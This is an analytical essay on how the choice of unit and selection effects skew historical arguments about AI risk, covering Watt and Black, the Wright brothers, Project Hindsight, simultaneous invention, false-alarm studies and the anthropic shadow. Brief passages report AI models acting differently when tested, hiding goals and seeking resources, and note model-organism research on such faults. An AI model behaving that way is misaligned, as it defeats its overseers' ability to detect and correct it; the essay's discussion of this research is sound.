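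The theory's date is no more certain than the engine's. Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, quotes the view that the modern science of heat began when people clearly distinguished heat from temperature, which was mainly Black's doing. But according to the encyclopedia entry *Black, Joseph*, nobody could persuade Black to publish these discoveries. His lectures appeared in 1803, after his death. Black's theory came a year before the condenser if we date it from when he knew it, but 38 years after if we date it from publication.

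This choice of dates affected an argument about AI in late 2021, when Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky discussed the development of dangerous AI in writing. When they considered whether an AI could design nanotechnology without inventing new abstract concepts, Ngo offered cars as a comparison. Cars have thousands of parts with particular jobs, he said, and some deep principles govern engines, but those principles weren't crucial to building early versions. Yudkowsky replied that this was "not historically true at all". Understanding quantities of heat was critical to making steam engines work, he said, and "it didn't happen until the math was there". Ngo accepted the correction, and a few minutes later he said he found the argument about nanotechnology fairly persuasive.

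Not all of their readers accepted it. One commenter found an article that dated thermodynamics to a century after the steam engine, and wondered whether Yudkowsky meant something more basic or had made a mistake. Another defended him, arguing that Watt's condenser, which drew on Black's research, made steam engines useful, and that the earlier engines were niche tools for pumping out mines.

Ngo conceded too much, because he had specified early versions, and Newcomen engines had been pumping water for half a century when Black made his measurement. Yudkowsky's claim holds only if an engine has to be cheap enough to use away from coal mines before it counts as working. That is a reasonable criterion, but it differs from the outcome Ngo had described, and neither of them mentioned the change.

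### Did Watt need Black?

Yudkowsky's defender relied on a link between two men who worked at the same college. The link is easier to check than most claims about theory and practice. Black, one of them, had noticed that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting warmer, and he called this hidden heat latent. By his measurements, turning boiling water into steam took as much heat as would have warmed the same weight of water by 810 degrees Fahrenheit if it could have stayed liquid.

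Watt came to the subject in 1763, when the college asked him to repair a model Newcomen engine with a two-inch cylinder, which ran for a few strokes and stopped. According to *James Watt, Instrument Maker*, he found that each stroke used several times the cylinder's volume in steam, because the cold water also chilled the metal, which the next charge of steam had to reheat. He also found that steam could bring about six times its own weight of water to the boiling point. This puzzled him, so he asked Black, who told him about latent heat.

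Cooling the cylinder on every stroke wasted fuel, but a cylinder that stayed hot gave hardly any power. Black's mentor William Cullen had shown that water boils at a much lower temperature in a vacuum, so Watt realised that condensed water in a hot cylinder would boil again and spoil the vacuum. He solved both problems with a separate, cold condenser.

Black therefore had the theory first, and Watt learned it before he had his idea. Black believed that he had suggested the improvement. John Robison, who edited his lectures, claimed that Watt himself said he owed the invention to Black's teaching. Watt rejected this about fifty years later, in *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*. He wrote that he was grateful for the knowledge of latent heat, but had never attended Black's lectures and could not regard his improvements as originating there. Latent heat had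 helped him calculate how much cold water to inject, but it "did not lead to the improvements". He attributed these to two facts: steam condenses on contact with cold bodies, and water boils in a vacuum at below 100 degrees Fahrenheit.

Watt wasn't a neutral witness, since he had spent years defending his patent, and he and his son took care to present the work as entirely his own. But Black also testified, for a patent trial in 1796–7, that Watt was the sole inventor, which is hard to reconcile with a claim to have supplied the main idea. According to University of Houston's *Watt and Black*, the historian Donald Fleming concluded, much as Watt did, that Watt came across the effects of latent heat in his own experiments and Black explained them afterwards.

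Popular accounts still disagree. An article from the physicists' society APS says Watt's early knowledge of latent heat enabled him to improve the engine. Distillations, a history-of-science magazine, says Watt improved the engine first and then learned from Black why it worked. Watt's own account fits neither version, since he learned about latent heat before he invented the condenser but says he didn't get the invention from it. John Lienhard, who wrote the Houston piece, concludes that invention must always precede understanding, but he generalizes from one case, and Watt understood quite well why a hot cylinder lost its vacuum.

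The case looks different again if we follow the study of heat after Black. The nineteenth-century historian Whewell thought that many of Watt's improvements depended on the laws of heat, and that Watt's observations helped to establish those laws. *James Watt, Chemist* (2014) argues that Watt's experiments on steam, which he undertook partly to improve the engine, led him to a theory of heat that went beyond Black's. At this level of detail, practice and theory alternated every few months.

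Whether Watt needed theory depends on what counts as theory. He did if a well-established fact such as Cullen's counts, but if theory has to explain the fact, he probably didn't, at least for the condenser. The question has further answers for the rest of his engine.

| Part of the work | How it came about |
|---|---|
| Separate condenser | Watt's measurements and Cullen's finding about boiling in a vacuum |
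| Pressure of expanding steam | Watt calculated it with logarithms |
| Piston seal | Watt tried leather, cork, asbestos, horse dung, vegetable oil and tallow |
| Accurate cylinder | The ironmaster John Wilkinson built a better boring machine |

The seal gave Watt the most trouble. He worked on the engine for nearly ten years after his idea, and steam kept leaking round the piston until 1775, when Wilkinson delivered a cylinder accurate to about a tenth of an inch. If we count components, two of these four involved theory or calculation. If we count the whole engine as one case, we have to decide whether it "needed theory" when any part did or only when every part did. The first definition would include almost any complicated machine, and the second almost none.

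### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

The Wright brothers' work raises the same problem, with fewer people involved. People who favour trial and error point out that no theory was good enough for the brothers to build an airplane from. The published tables of air pressure on wings were unreliable, so the Wrights discarded them and made their own measurements. They learned from experience and could not have solved the problem of control without eventually flying.

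One commenter on AI safety called this true but misleading. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died after losing control in the air. To avoid his fate, the Wrights had to solve most of the problem *before* they risked a powered airplane. They watched birds, flew gliders as kites from the ground, stayed low over soft sand when they piloted the gliders themselves, and built a wind tunnel. Their rival Samuel Langley put power ahead of control, and his last machine crashed into the water.

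How much trial and error the Wrights needed depends on what we count as a trial. They tested up to 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel and made hundreds of glides, then succeeded on their second attempt at powered flight, in December 1903. They were among the most persistent experimenters of their day if we count any test of a wing, but they used almost no trial and error if we count only attempts at powered flight.

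The wind tunnel is hard to classify because it produced measurements, which are neither a theory of flight nor attempts to fly. A table of lift for different wing shapes doesn't explain why wings lift, but it helps with wings nobody has built yet, which is much of what people want from a theory. Black's and Cullen's experiments helped Watt in a similar way. If the only categories are "theory first" and "practice first", whoever is counting has to put these cases in one or the other, and the total will mostly reflect those choices.

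The commenter asked what could take the place of the wind tunnel for AI. Another pointed out that, unlike a model wing, an AI system might behave well while it was being tested and then badly once it had the chance.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to settle the question by counting. One of them, the Department of Defense, wanted to know what its research had contributed to its weapons. In Project Hindsight, teams compared each of several recent weapons systems with one that had done a similar job 10 to 20 years earlier. They traced the improvements back to "events", separate pieces of research or development that the newer system used. They identified 710 events, of which 9% were science and 91% technology. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research done with no application in mind.

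The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected science, commissioned a reply. Its study, TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science), traced the origins of a handful of civilian innovations, such as the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, back about fifty years or more. It classified about 70% of the events in those histories as "non-mission" research, roughly the same category as undirected science. Both studies reached results that suited the agencies that paid for them.

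The usual explanation for the difference is that Hindsight didn't look back far enough. Its teams had about three months for each system and looked only at contributions made since the Second World War, but basic research often takes longer than that to be put to use. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones.

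We can use these figures to estimate how much the look-back period matters. We start with 100 events from TRACES, 70 of them non-mission, and assume that the other 30 were spread over time like the mission-oriented ones. We then remove every event older than the cut-off.

| Look-back period | Non-mission events left | Other events left | Non-mission share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full period | 70 | 30 | 70% |
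| 20 years | 21 | 18.6 | 53% |
| 10 years | 10.5 | 11.4 | 48% |

Even with a ten-year look-back period, TRACES would have credited undirected science with nearly half of the events, compared with 0.3% in Hindsight, so the look-back period explains only part of the difference. The studies also examined different products, and a new weapon can reuse most of the science behind the one it replaces. Hindsight left out this shared science and measured only what was needed to get from one generation to the next, which can be almost all engineering even if the first generation could not have been built without physics.

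They also defined an event differently. Hindsight gave every event the same weight, and the transistor was one of its few events from basic science. As one event out of 710, the transistor counted the same as a minor change to a component, although many of the other improvements relied on it. Splitting it into the discoveries that led to it would have raised basic science's share of the events without changing any facts about the weapons.

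After the quarrel ended, Chait, Lyons and colleagues used the same method between 2004 and 2006 to study the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. Their unit was the "critical technology event". It suits someone who has to take a weapon from design to production, but nobody can use it to determine whether a new kind of technology needs a new science.

### When two people invent the same thing

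In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including the calculus, the telephone, the steamboat and the theory of natural selection. They took it as evidence that inventions are more or less inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts. On this view, Elisha Gray would have invented the telephone if Alexander Graham Bell hadn't.

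One objection is that two people invent "the same thing" only under a broad description. Bell and Gray both found a way to send speech along a wire, but their first designs differed. The several inventors of the steamboat built boats that shared little besides steam power. Every invention has a single inventor if we describe it in enough detail, and nearly all have hundreds if we describe them as loosely as "a faster way to travel".

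Watt's invention can be defined more or less broadly. John Smeaton, the leading British engineer of the time, was also experimenting with a model steam engine in 1765. He measured and adjusted the parts of Newcomen's design, and his engine of 1775 for a Cornish mine burned about 60% as much coal as the two it replaced. If the invention is "a much more economical steam engine", Smeaton and Watt made it independently within a few years of each other, but if it is the separate condenser, Smeaton didn't make it. The difference mattered to the mine's owners, who had Watt install an engine in 1777 with about twice the power of Smeaton's best.

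Latent heat is a similar case. Watt found that a little steam heats a lot of water, but he had to ask Black why. He later said that he had "stumbled upon" one of the facts supporting Black's theory. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* calls this a rediscovery of latent heat. That may be close enough for a historian interested in the spread of experimental methods, but Watt did not work out the theory himself.

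People in AI rely on the same idea when they say, "If we don't build it, others will." This justifies building a system only if others would build one at about the same time that matches it in whatever respect matters. A company that expects a rival to have an equally capable model within months has a fair case if the danger comes from capability alone. The case is weaker if the danger comes from a particular feature, such as a training method that rivals may never adopt. A project can also affect how many competitors it has. Matthew Boulton, the manufacturer who became Watt's partner, had been experimenting with a steam engine of his own but dropped it when he saw Watt's work. When a project removes a competitor in this way, the number still at work understates how replaceable the project was. A project can also create competitors by showing that the thing is possible.

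Companies sometimes add that their own version will be safer than anyone else's. This argument describes the technology at two levels of detail. The company is claiming to be replaceable as a builder of "a very powerful AI" but not as a builder of "a very powerful AI built with care". Both claims may be true, but the long record of simultaneous invention bears only on the first, so the company can't cite it in support of the whole argument.

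### How hard is alignment?

People also compare alignment with past projects when they estimate how difficult it will be. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the technical problem as "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", of the kind humanity has solved many times. He is pessimistic mainly because he believes almost nobody is working on the hardest parts.

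Soares's unit is a whole science, and the base rate for sciences looks excellent, partly because we tend to call something a science once people have made progress in it. But he adds a condition that changes the unit. He thinks people will probably have to master general intelligence before they have spent much time working with machines that have it, because he expects such machines to kill us within a few years otherwise. Thermodynamics doesn't meet this condition, since Clausius could look back on about 150 years of steam engines, including their failures. The relevant cases are fields that people mastered *before* they had much experience with what they were studying, and there are far fewer of those.

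Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of difficulty that has shaped much of the recent argument. It runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" to "impossible". The three middle points are different kinds of unit. The steam engine is a technology that thousands of people improved over two centuries. Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the moon, was a project with a budget and a deadline. P versus NP is the mathematical question, dating from 1971, of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

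Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He wrote that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, alignment is in the trivial or steam-engine part of the scale, and he expects them to succeed. But he thinks the Apollo level is still quite possible, because the problems so far have been the easy versions. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, and the misaligned models found so far were mostly easy to detect, often because they wrote out their bad intentions. He worries more about models that learn to pursue goals over long periods in the real world, because they would have reasons to seek resources and hide their goals.

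One of his proposals resembles the Wrights' wind tunnel. Researchers would deliberately build "model organisms", AI systems with a known fault, and practise finding and correcting the fault before it appeared by accident in a system where they couldn't check.

A reply the next month, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argued that we would probably still die if that were true. It picks another engine. Savery patented his pump in 1698, but the essay regards the steam-powered vehicle that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769 as the first steam engine in the modern sense. Cugnot left out the brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly drove into a wall. The essay asks the reader to imagine building that vehicle in 1765 if any mistake were fatal. A method that works on today's AI might similarly fail on a much more capable one, and the developers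 might not get a second attempt.

Several commenters objected that this misreads the scale. One thought that, by definition, nobody in a steam-engine world has to succeed the first time. Another said that "as hard as the steam engine" could mean either that alignment raises the same sort of safety problems or that it takes the same total effort. This commenter had always read the axis as roughly a number of person-hours. The essay is a fair warning against the first meaning but has little bearing on the second, since a problem that takes very little work can still kill everyone who gets it wrong.

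In early 2026, another contributor to the debate tried to quantify the effort interpretation, mostly using rough estimates produced with the help of AI models.

| Work | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, total needed | 6,000–60,000 |
| AI safety and alignment so far | 3,600–27,000 |

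If the scale measures effort, P versus NP belongs next to the steam engine and Apollo belongs far above both. The order makes sense only if the last step measures something else, such as how little extra money and people help. The first two rows also required a decision about the unit. The estimate counts only safety work on steam engines but all work on rockets, because the author thought it too hard to separate safety from the rest of rocketry. That choice makes Apollo look harder by comparison.

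The author guessed that alignment was 10% to 20% done, and probably harder than steam-engine safety but easier than Apollo. Dividing the work so far by those percentages gives a total between 18,000 person-years (3,600 ÷ 0.2) and 270,000 (27,000 ÷ 0.1). The low end is within the normal range for steam-engine safety, and the high end is nine times the upper estimate for steam-engine safety. The guess about how much is done matters as much as anything in the historical record. It comes from the author's own judgment of alignment research, which is the inside view that the historical comparison was supposed to replace.

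### Testing a unit before using it

No unit is correct for every purpose, but some are bad for any purpose, and a few checks will catch most of them.

Researchers should choose the unit before they count. Suppose each of ten technologies, like the steam engine, has at least one pair of dates that puts theory first and another that puts practice first. Someone who chooses the dates afterwards can report ten to nil in either direction without making a factual error. A rule written in advance prevents this. Under one possible rule, a case is a design change that at least halved the cost of doing something, its date is that of the first working version, and theory came first if the inventor used a general result that somebody else had already established. The condenser then counts as theory first because of Cullen, whatever we decide about Black. Another rule might reverse that, but a critic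 could see which rule produced the total.

It also helps to check whether other people can apply the rule. One way is to have two readers classify the same 20 histories separately. If they agree on 16, or 80%, how good that is depends on how often they would agree by chance. If each reader puts half of the cases under "theory first", they would agree half the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, is then (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is respectable. If each puts only 10% there, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, so 80% is slightly worse than guessing. Readers are likely to agree poorly on terms like "theory" and "the same invention" until somebody defines them.

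A unit can pass both checks and still be useless because it is unrelated to the mechanism in dispute. Dates alone are a poor guide to whether an invention depended on theory. Black measured the heat in steam a year before Watt invented the condenser, but by Watt's account the measurement played no part in the invention. The dispute is over whether inventors could have managed without the theory, so each case should consist of a problem that somebody had to solve and what they used to solve it.

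Alignment also requires the machine to be safe, as well as to work. Newcomen's engine worked in 1712 without any theory of heat. Boilers kept exploding and killing people through most of the nineteenth century, and by the 2026 estimate steam engines didn't become reasonably safe until about 1900. By then engineers had thermodynamics, better valves, materials testing and decades of boiler inspections. They also had many accidents to learn from. Practice therefore came more than a century before theory if the case is an engine that pumps water, but theory came first if the case is an engine that is reasonably safe to be near.

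## Building the list of cases and finding the missing ones

A definition of the unit is useful only once somebody has found the cases it covers. People who argue about AI seldom compile their own list and instead rely on examples they remember or on a collection somebody else made. A case reaches them only if somebody tried the technology, somebody wrote about it, the record survived, and a later reader thought it worth repeating.

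Pessimists Archive, a website of old newspaper clippings about fears of new technology, is an example of a source that may leave out fears that came true. Its stated purpose is to teach people about the history of "technophobia and moral panics", and organisations that want to defend technological progress support it. Contributors have more reason to send in warnings about bicycles, which proved unfounded, than warnings about asbestos, which proved correct. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whose praise the Pessimists Archive newsletter reprints, wondered whether the site would feature today's statements about AI and human extinction once the alarm "dies down". A list that included fears only after they died down would exclude any that came true.

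### Survivorship bias and cherry-picking

Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) defines survivorship bias as the bias that comes from treating people who survived an event as typical of the larger group. People often use the term more loosely, for any unrepresentative list. A list of technologies leads to survivorship bias only if dangerous technologies have a different chance of staying on it from harmless ones and the person counting treats the list as complete. A filter that removes dangerous and harmless technologies at the same rate shortens the list but leaves the danger rate about right.

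Unlike survivorship bias, cherry-picking is done by the person arguing, who leaves out known cases that don't fit. We can correct it by making that person count the whole list. This doesn't correct survivorship bias, because the missing cases disappeared before anyone started counting, so even an honest person who counts every entry will get the wrong rate. Correcting that rate requires a different list or an estimate of what is missing from this one.

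Thomas gives an example in which the same people can be worthless or excellent evidence, depending on when they were chosen. David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing about the diet, since he would have found some centenarians even if it were quite unhealthy. But if he had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, he would have good evidence for the diet.

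### The argument from overestimated risks

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI will save the world*, an essay against the "moral panic" over AI, which is central to many of the start-ups he invests in (Fortune, 2023). He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off such a panic, and he cited Pessimists Archive as evidence.

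LeCun made much the same argument in a public debate that month. He said that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe at 50 km/h. He also brought up the printing press in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, when the magazine asked about the misuse of freely available AI models. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he applied the same reasoning to jobs, predicting that new ones would replace the old as they had after earlier changes in technology.

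The argument has five steps:

1. Many technologies that we use today caused alarm when they were new.
2. Most of that alarm proved unfounded.
3. So alarm about a new technology is usually unfounded.
4. AI is a new technology that causes alarm.
5. So the alarm about AI is probably unfounded.

Some people state the general claim without the "usually". Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, writes that an "unnecessary and overblown existential panic" has always come with any new technology. Thalidomide alone refutes this, because doctors prescribed it with little alarm until it had caused birth defects in thousands of babies.

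The usual objection is that the argument takes its cases from technologies we use today but applies its conclusion to new technologies in general. When people rightly feared a technology, they often stopped using it, so it is missing from the list. Hydrogen-filled passenger airships and various pesticides and food additives are missing for this reason. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that people overestimated the risks of technologies that turned out to be safe, which is true by definition. To apply it to AI, we would have to know already that AI is safe.

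This is mostly right, but some dangerous technologies stay in use because they are also very useful. Andreessen's list includes the car, and road crashes kill more than a million people a year. He concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, but says that these technologies often did enormous good too. His argument is easier to defend if the outcome is "worth having on balance" than if it is "harmless", but someone who fears extinction isn't worried about a harm that the benefits might outweigh. LeCun's example of the Church has a similar problem. He says the Church feared losing control of doctrine because of printing. That fear was well founded, even if most of us are glad of the result, since printers went on to spread Luther's writings across Europe.

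The best reply to the objection is that the record includes technologies that were regulated or abandoned. People noticed that hydrogen airships were dangerous and stopped flying in them. If societies have usually responded to dangerous technologies this way, they may do the same with dangerous AI. Laws on product safety, fraud and discrimination already apply to some of what AI does.

That is a reasonable argument, but a different one. If people deal with dangers partly because somebody raises the alarm, their success in doing so can't support the advice to stop worrying. The argument also requires the first accidents to be small enough to learn from. The fire on the airship *Hindenburg* in 1937 killed 36 people, which was enough to end the airship business, but nobody could ban a technology after an accident that killed everyone.

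### How much abandonment changes the rate

Suppose people fear 100 new technologies, of which 30 are dangerous. Over the following decades they abandon 27 of the dangerous ones and keep all 70 harmless ones. Someone who looks only at the technologies still in use will find 73, of which 3 are dangerous. The apparent danger rate is 3 ÷ 73, or about 4%, when the true rate was 30%.

The size of the error depends on how many harmless technologies people also give up.

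| Dangerous ones abandoned | Harmless ones abandoned | Still in use | Danger rate among those still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 73 | 4% |
| 27 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 59 | 5% |
| 27 of 30 | 63 of 70 | 10 | 30% |

In the last row, 90 of the 100 technologies have vanished, but the rate is still correct because people abandoned 90% of each kind. A long list of missing cases therefore doesn't show that a rate is biased. Most technologies disappear for ordinary reasons, such as a cheaper competitor, and the rate is biased only to the extent that dangerous technologies disappear more often than others.

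Which cases go missing also depends on how broadly a case is defined, because whole fields of technology rarely disappear but particular designs often do. Lists of exaggerated fears usually include aviation but mostly leave out the passenger airship. Someone who warned against flying in general in 1930 was too gloomy, but may have been right about the danger of hydrogen airships.

Suppose the 100 technologies are designs, ten in each of ten fields, and three in every field are dangerous. If people abandon 27 of the 30 dangerous designs, each field still has its seven harmless ones, so all ten fields survive and a list of fields has no missing cases. But the three remaining dangerous designs are in at most three fields, so at least seven fields contain only harmless designs today, although all ten once contained dangerous ones. Because a list of fields doesn't show the abandoned designs, a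 researcher who counts fields has to record whether each one ever contained a dangerous design, and that means checking the individual designs. The survival of fields suggests that people will still be building AI systems in fifty years, which hardly anyone disputes, but it is no evidence that a particular kind of system is safe.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner searched for false alarms and checked each of the 88 cases they found in which critics had accused regulators of acting against a risk that wasn't real. Their study, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, is a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). It draws on an earlier article, *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

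A case counted as a false alarm only if the authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk didn't exist. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions. In about a third of the cases, the risk was real. Acid rain, for example, had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, though critics had dismissed it. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain or in dispute. In the rest, regulators had never acted, or the critics had looked at only one of several risks, or removing one risk would have created another. Nitrites in bacon, for instance, can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism.

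The four that stood up are an odd collection:

| Case | What the US authorities did |
|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight | Decided in 1971 to have more corn planted, expecting the blight to return |
| Swine flu | Set out in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population, and reached 40 million people |
| Saccharin | Required a warning label from 1977 |
| Food irradiation | Were reluctant to allow it |

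Someone who wants to know how often people wrongly fear a new technology has only two cases here, a sweetener and a way of killing germs in food, because blight and flu aren't technologies.

The study shows that people who complain about false alarms are often wrong about them. It is much weaker evidence that false alarms are rare, because it excluded relevant cases. Hansen and Tickner left out the belief that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, since no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but a study of fears would have to include it, because the fear was false and caused vaccination in Britain to fall. The third of cases that are unsettled can't yet be counted as either real risks or false alarms. If every case outside the "real risks" group were a false alarm in the everyday sense, there would be about 59, so the share of the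 88 cases that were false alarms could be anywhere from 5% to 67%.

The sampling frame is a bigger limitation. Hansen and Tickner searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and took most of their cases from a handful of works. They suspect that some of the accusations of false alarm were part of an industry strategy to manufacture doubt. Their figure of 4 in 88 is the share of these accusations that were correct. To find out how often regulators raise false alarms, we would need a list of all the times they acted on a suspected risk. Four mistakes in 40 such decisions would be 10%, and four in 4,000 would be 0.1%.

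Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers. For ignored dangers, they could cite the agency's first volume, from 2001, but all its case studies were of hazards where early warnings had gone unheeded, so it can't show how common such hazards are. The volume's editors also invited industry representatives to send in examples of unnecessary precaution and got nothing suitable. This is more persuasive, because industry had every reason to supply a good example if it knew of one.

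### Forecasts that nobody remembers

The same kind of filter works against experts who call something impossible. People remember Rutherford's "moonshine" because he was wrong, but hardly anyone repeats correct denials, because they are dull. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on coffee mentions one such case, perpetual motion, which people correctly called impossible. As with panics, we can't learn much from the famous failures until somebody has counted the accurate denials too.

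Suppose experts call 100 things impossible and are right about 90 of them. If later writers record eight of the ten mistakes but only two of the 90 correct denials, the failure rate among the recorded cases will be 80% instead of 10%. Correct denials are also hard to count. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines. It has been right about every such machine since, but this could be counted as one correct prediction or as thousands.

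A more recent argument from track records has a related weakness. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, asks readers to choose between two groups of experts. He says one has called AI a bubble and a con for over a decade and has repeatedly been wrong, while the other has made wild-sounding predictions and has been right. He is correct that the sceptics he names did badly at predicting how capable AI would become. But a group defined by its successes will have a good record whatever its members' skill, because people whose equally wild predictions failed are left out. His comparison would be much stronger if it included everyone who made public forecasts about AI in 2016 and grouped them by what they believed then. The successes he describes are also mainly about what AI can do, and neither group has a record yet on whether it will cause a catastrophe.

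### Failed programmes and discontinued products

Data on technological progress omit failures too. Suppose five batteries are on sale, storing 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180 units of energy per kilogram, for an average of 140. Within a year, the makers withdraw the two weakest, which raises the average to 160. A chart based on the current catalogue then shows a 14% improvement for the year, even though no battery got better.

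A chart of the best performance so far avoids that error, but it can't show a decline. Airline passengers lost the option of supersonic travel when Concorde retired in 2003, yet a chart of record speeds stays level from then on. Such a chart also leaves out every attempt that fell short of the record. And people only chart a technology if it has a record they cared about, so even a careful study of trends, such as the one by AI Impacts, begins with technologies that had some success.

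Failed research programmes also drop out of the record, and their absence matters more for forecasts of AI. Suppose 20 programmes set out to solve comparable problems. Eight succeed after 15 years each, and the other twelve give up after 30. Historians write about the eight, and a reader of their books will conclude that such problems take 15 years. Including the failures, the programmes worked for 8 × 15 + 12 × 30 = 480 years and produced eight successes, or one for every 60 years of work. The outside view for Kahneman's textbook team had the same problem, since Seymour Fox's figure of seven to ten years covered only the teams that had finished. Fox also mentioned the teams that had not, but a list of published textbooks would have left them out.

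AI research has also had failures of this kind. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers for AI around logical inference. It fell far short of its aims, and it does not appear on a chart of the best AI systems of each year. If we leave out such projects, progress looks steadier than it was, and the approaches people were funding at the time seem to have usually worked.

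### When nobody is left to keep the list

Predictions that the world will end are subject to the most extreme selection effect. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, responds to current fears about AI by listing earlier prophecies. A British prime minister said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilization, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war. Neither prediction came true. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, however, nobody would be around to list it, so it seems we can learn nothing from the fact that every such prediction has failed.

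*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses a simple model of a supervolcano to argue that survivors underestimate how often deadly disasters happen. Suppose the volcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Half of all possible histories have no eruption, and another 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% have an eruption that people survive. Among the histories with anybody left to study them, the share with an eruption is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 1 in 11. The survivors therefore see a rate of 9% when the true rate is 50%, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the event, the worse the underestimate. For events that nobody could survive, the paper concludes that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". The term *anthropic shadow* refers to the part of history that nobody could have lived to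 observe.

Thomas accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out half of the evidence, so no correction is needed. Surviving for a long time is itself evidence that deadly events are rare. Suppose people look back on eleven periods, one of which had an eruption, and want to know whether the true rate is 50% or 9% (1 in 11).

| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 50% | Probability if the rate is 9% | Which rate it favours |
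|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all eleven periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 9%, by 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that humanity survived | 0.39 | 0.099 | 50%, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 9%, by 72 to 1 |

The middle row is the anthropic shadow. Given that we survived, we would expect a quiet record even if eruptions were common. But survival was very unlikely if eruptions were common, so our survival is evidence that they are rare, and this more than offsets the shadow. The combined odds of 72 to 1 are exactly what we would get by ignoring survival and asking which rate better fits one eruption in eleven periods.

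Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian in no danger from volcanoes on Earth, who studies the same geological record. Unlike a person on Earth, she could have discovered that everyone on Earth was dead. But both know the same facts about the eruptions, so he thinks they should estimate the same rate.

The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* reached a similar conclusion with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. Someone who pulls the trigger and survives should be almost sure of having picked the safer gun. A player who insists that survival proves nothing, because a dead player couldn't have noticed, has no reason to keep the same gun for a second round. Switching guns gives a chance of about 1 in 1,000 of surviving both rounds, compared with about 50% for keeping the same one.

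According to the essay, the correction can work only if there are very many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. It is hard to say what "the same point" would mean for aliens. Some researchers still accept the shadow but think its effect is limited. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years.

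Thomas has the stronger argument. Survivorship bias ruins a list of feared technologies but not the record of human survival, because the two were selected differently. People compiled the list from the technologies that were left, and would have found plenty of harmless ones however many had been dangerous, whereas nobody chose to study humanity because it had lasted. David's two groups of centenarians differ in the same way.

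Survival can therefore count as evidence, and the longer it has lasted, the stronger the evidence. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used our species' 200,000 years of existence to argue that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. At that rate, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been less than one in a million. They worried that the anthropic shadow might distort the estimate, but Thomas shows that it makes no difference in their model. However, their record covers natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes, and the record for technologies that might kill everyone begins only around 1945. Even if the risk since then had been 1% every year, humanity would have had about a 44% chance of reaching 2026. Mueller's failed prophecies are fair evidence against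 anyone who thought the end was certain, but they can't rule out a risk of 1% a year, which most people would find alarming.

### Repairing the list

One way to find missing cases is to use a list that somebody made for another purpose. American mail-order catalogues from around 1900, for example, offered both sewing machines and arsenic wafers for the complexion. The companies chose products they could sell, regardless of whether later readers would consider them dangerous, so anyone who follows up every new product in such a catalogue will find the dangerous ones along with the rest. Hansen and Tickner also took their cases from other people, but those people had been arguing about false alarms and had chosen their examples for that purpose. A catalogue still leaves out products that never reached the market, and it doesn't record which products people feared, so a researcher would have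 to look that up in the newspapers of the time.

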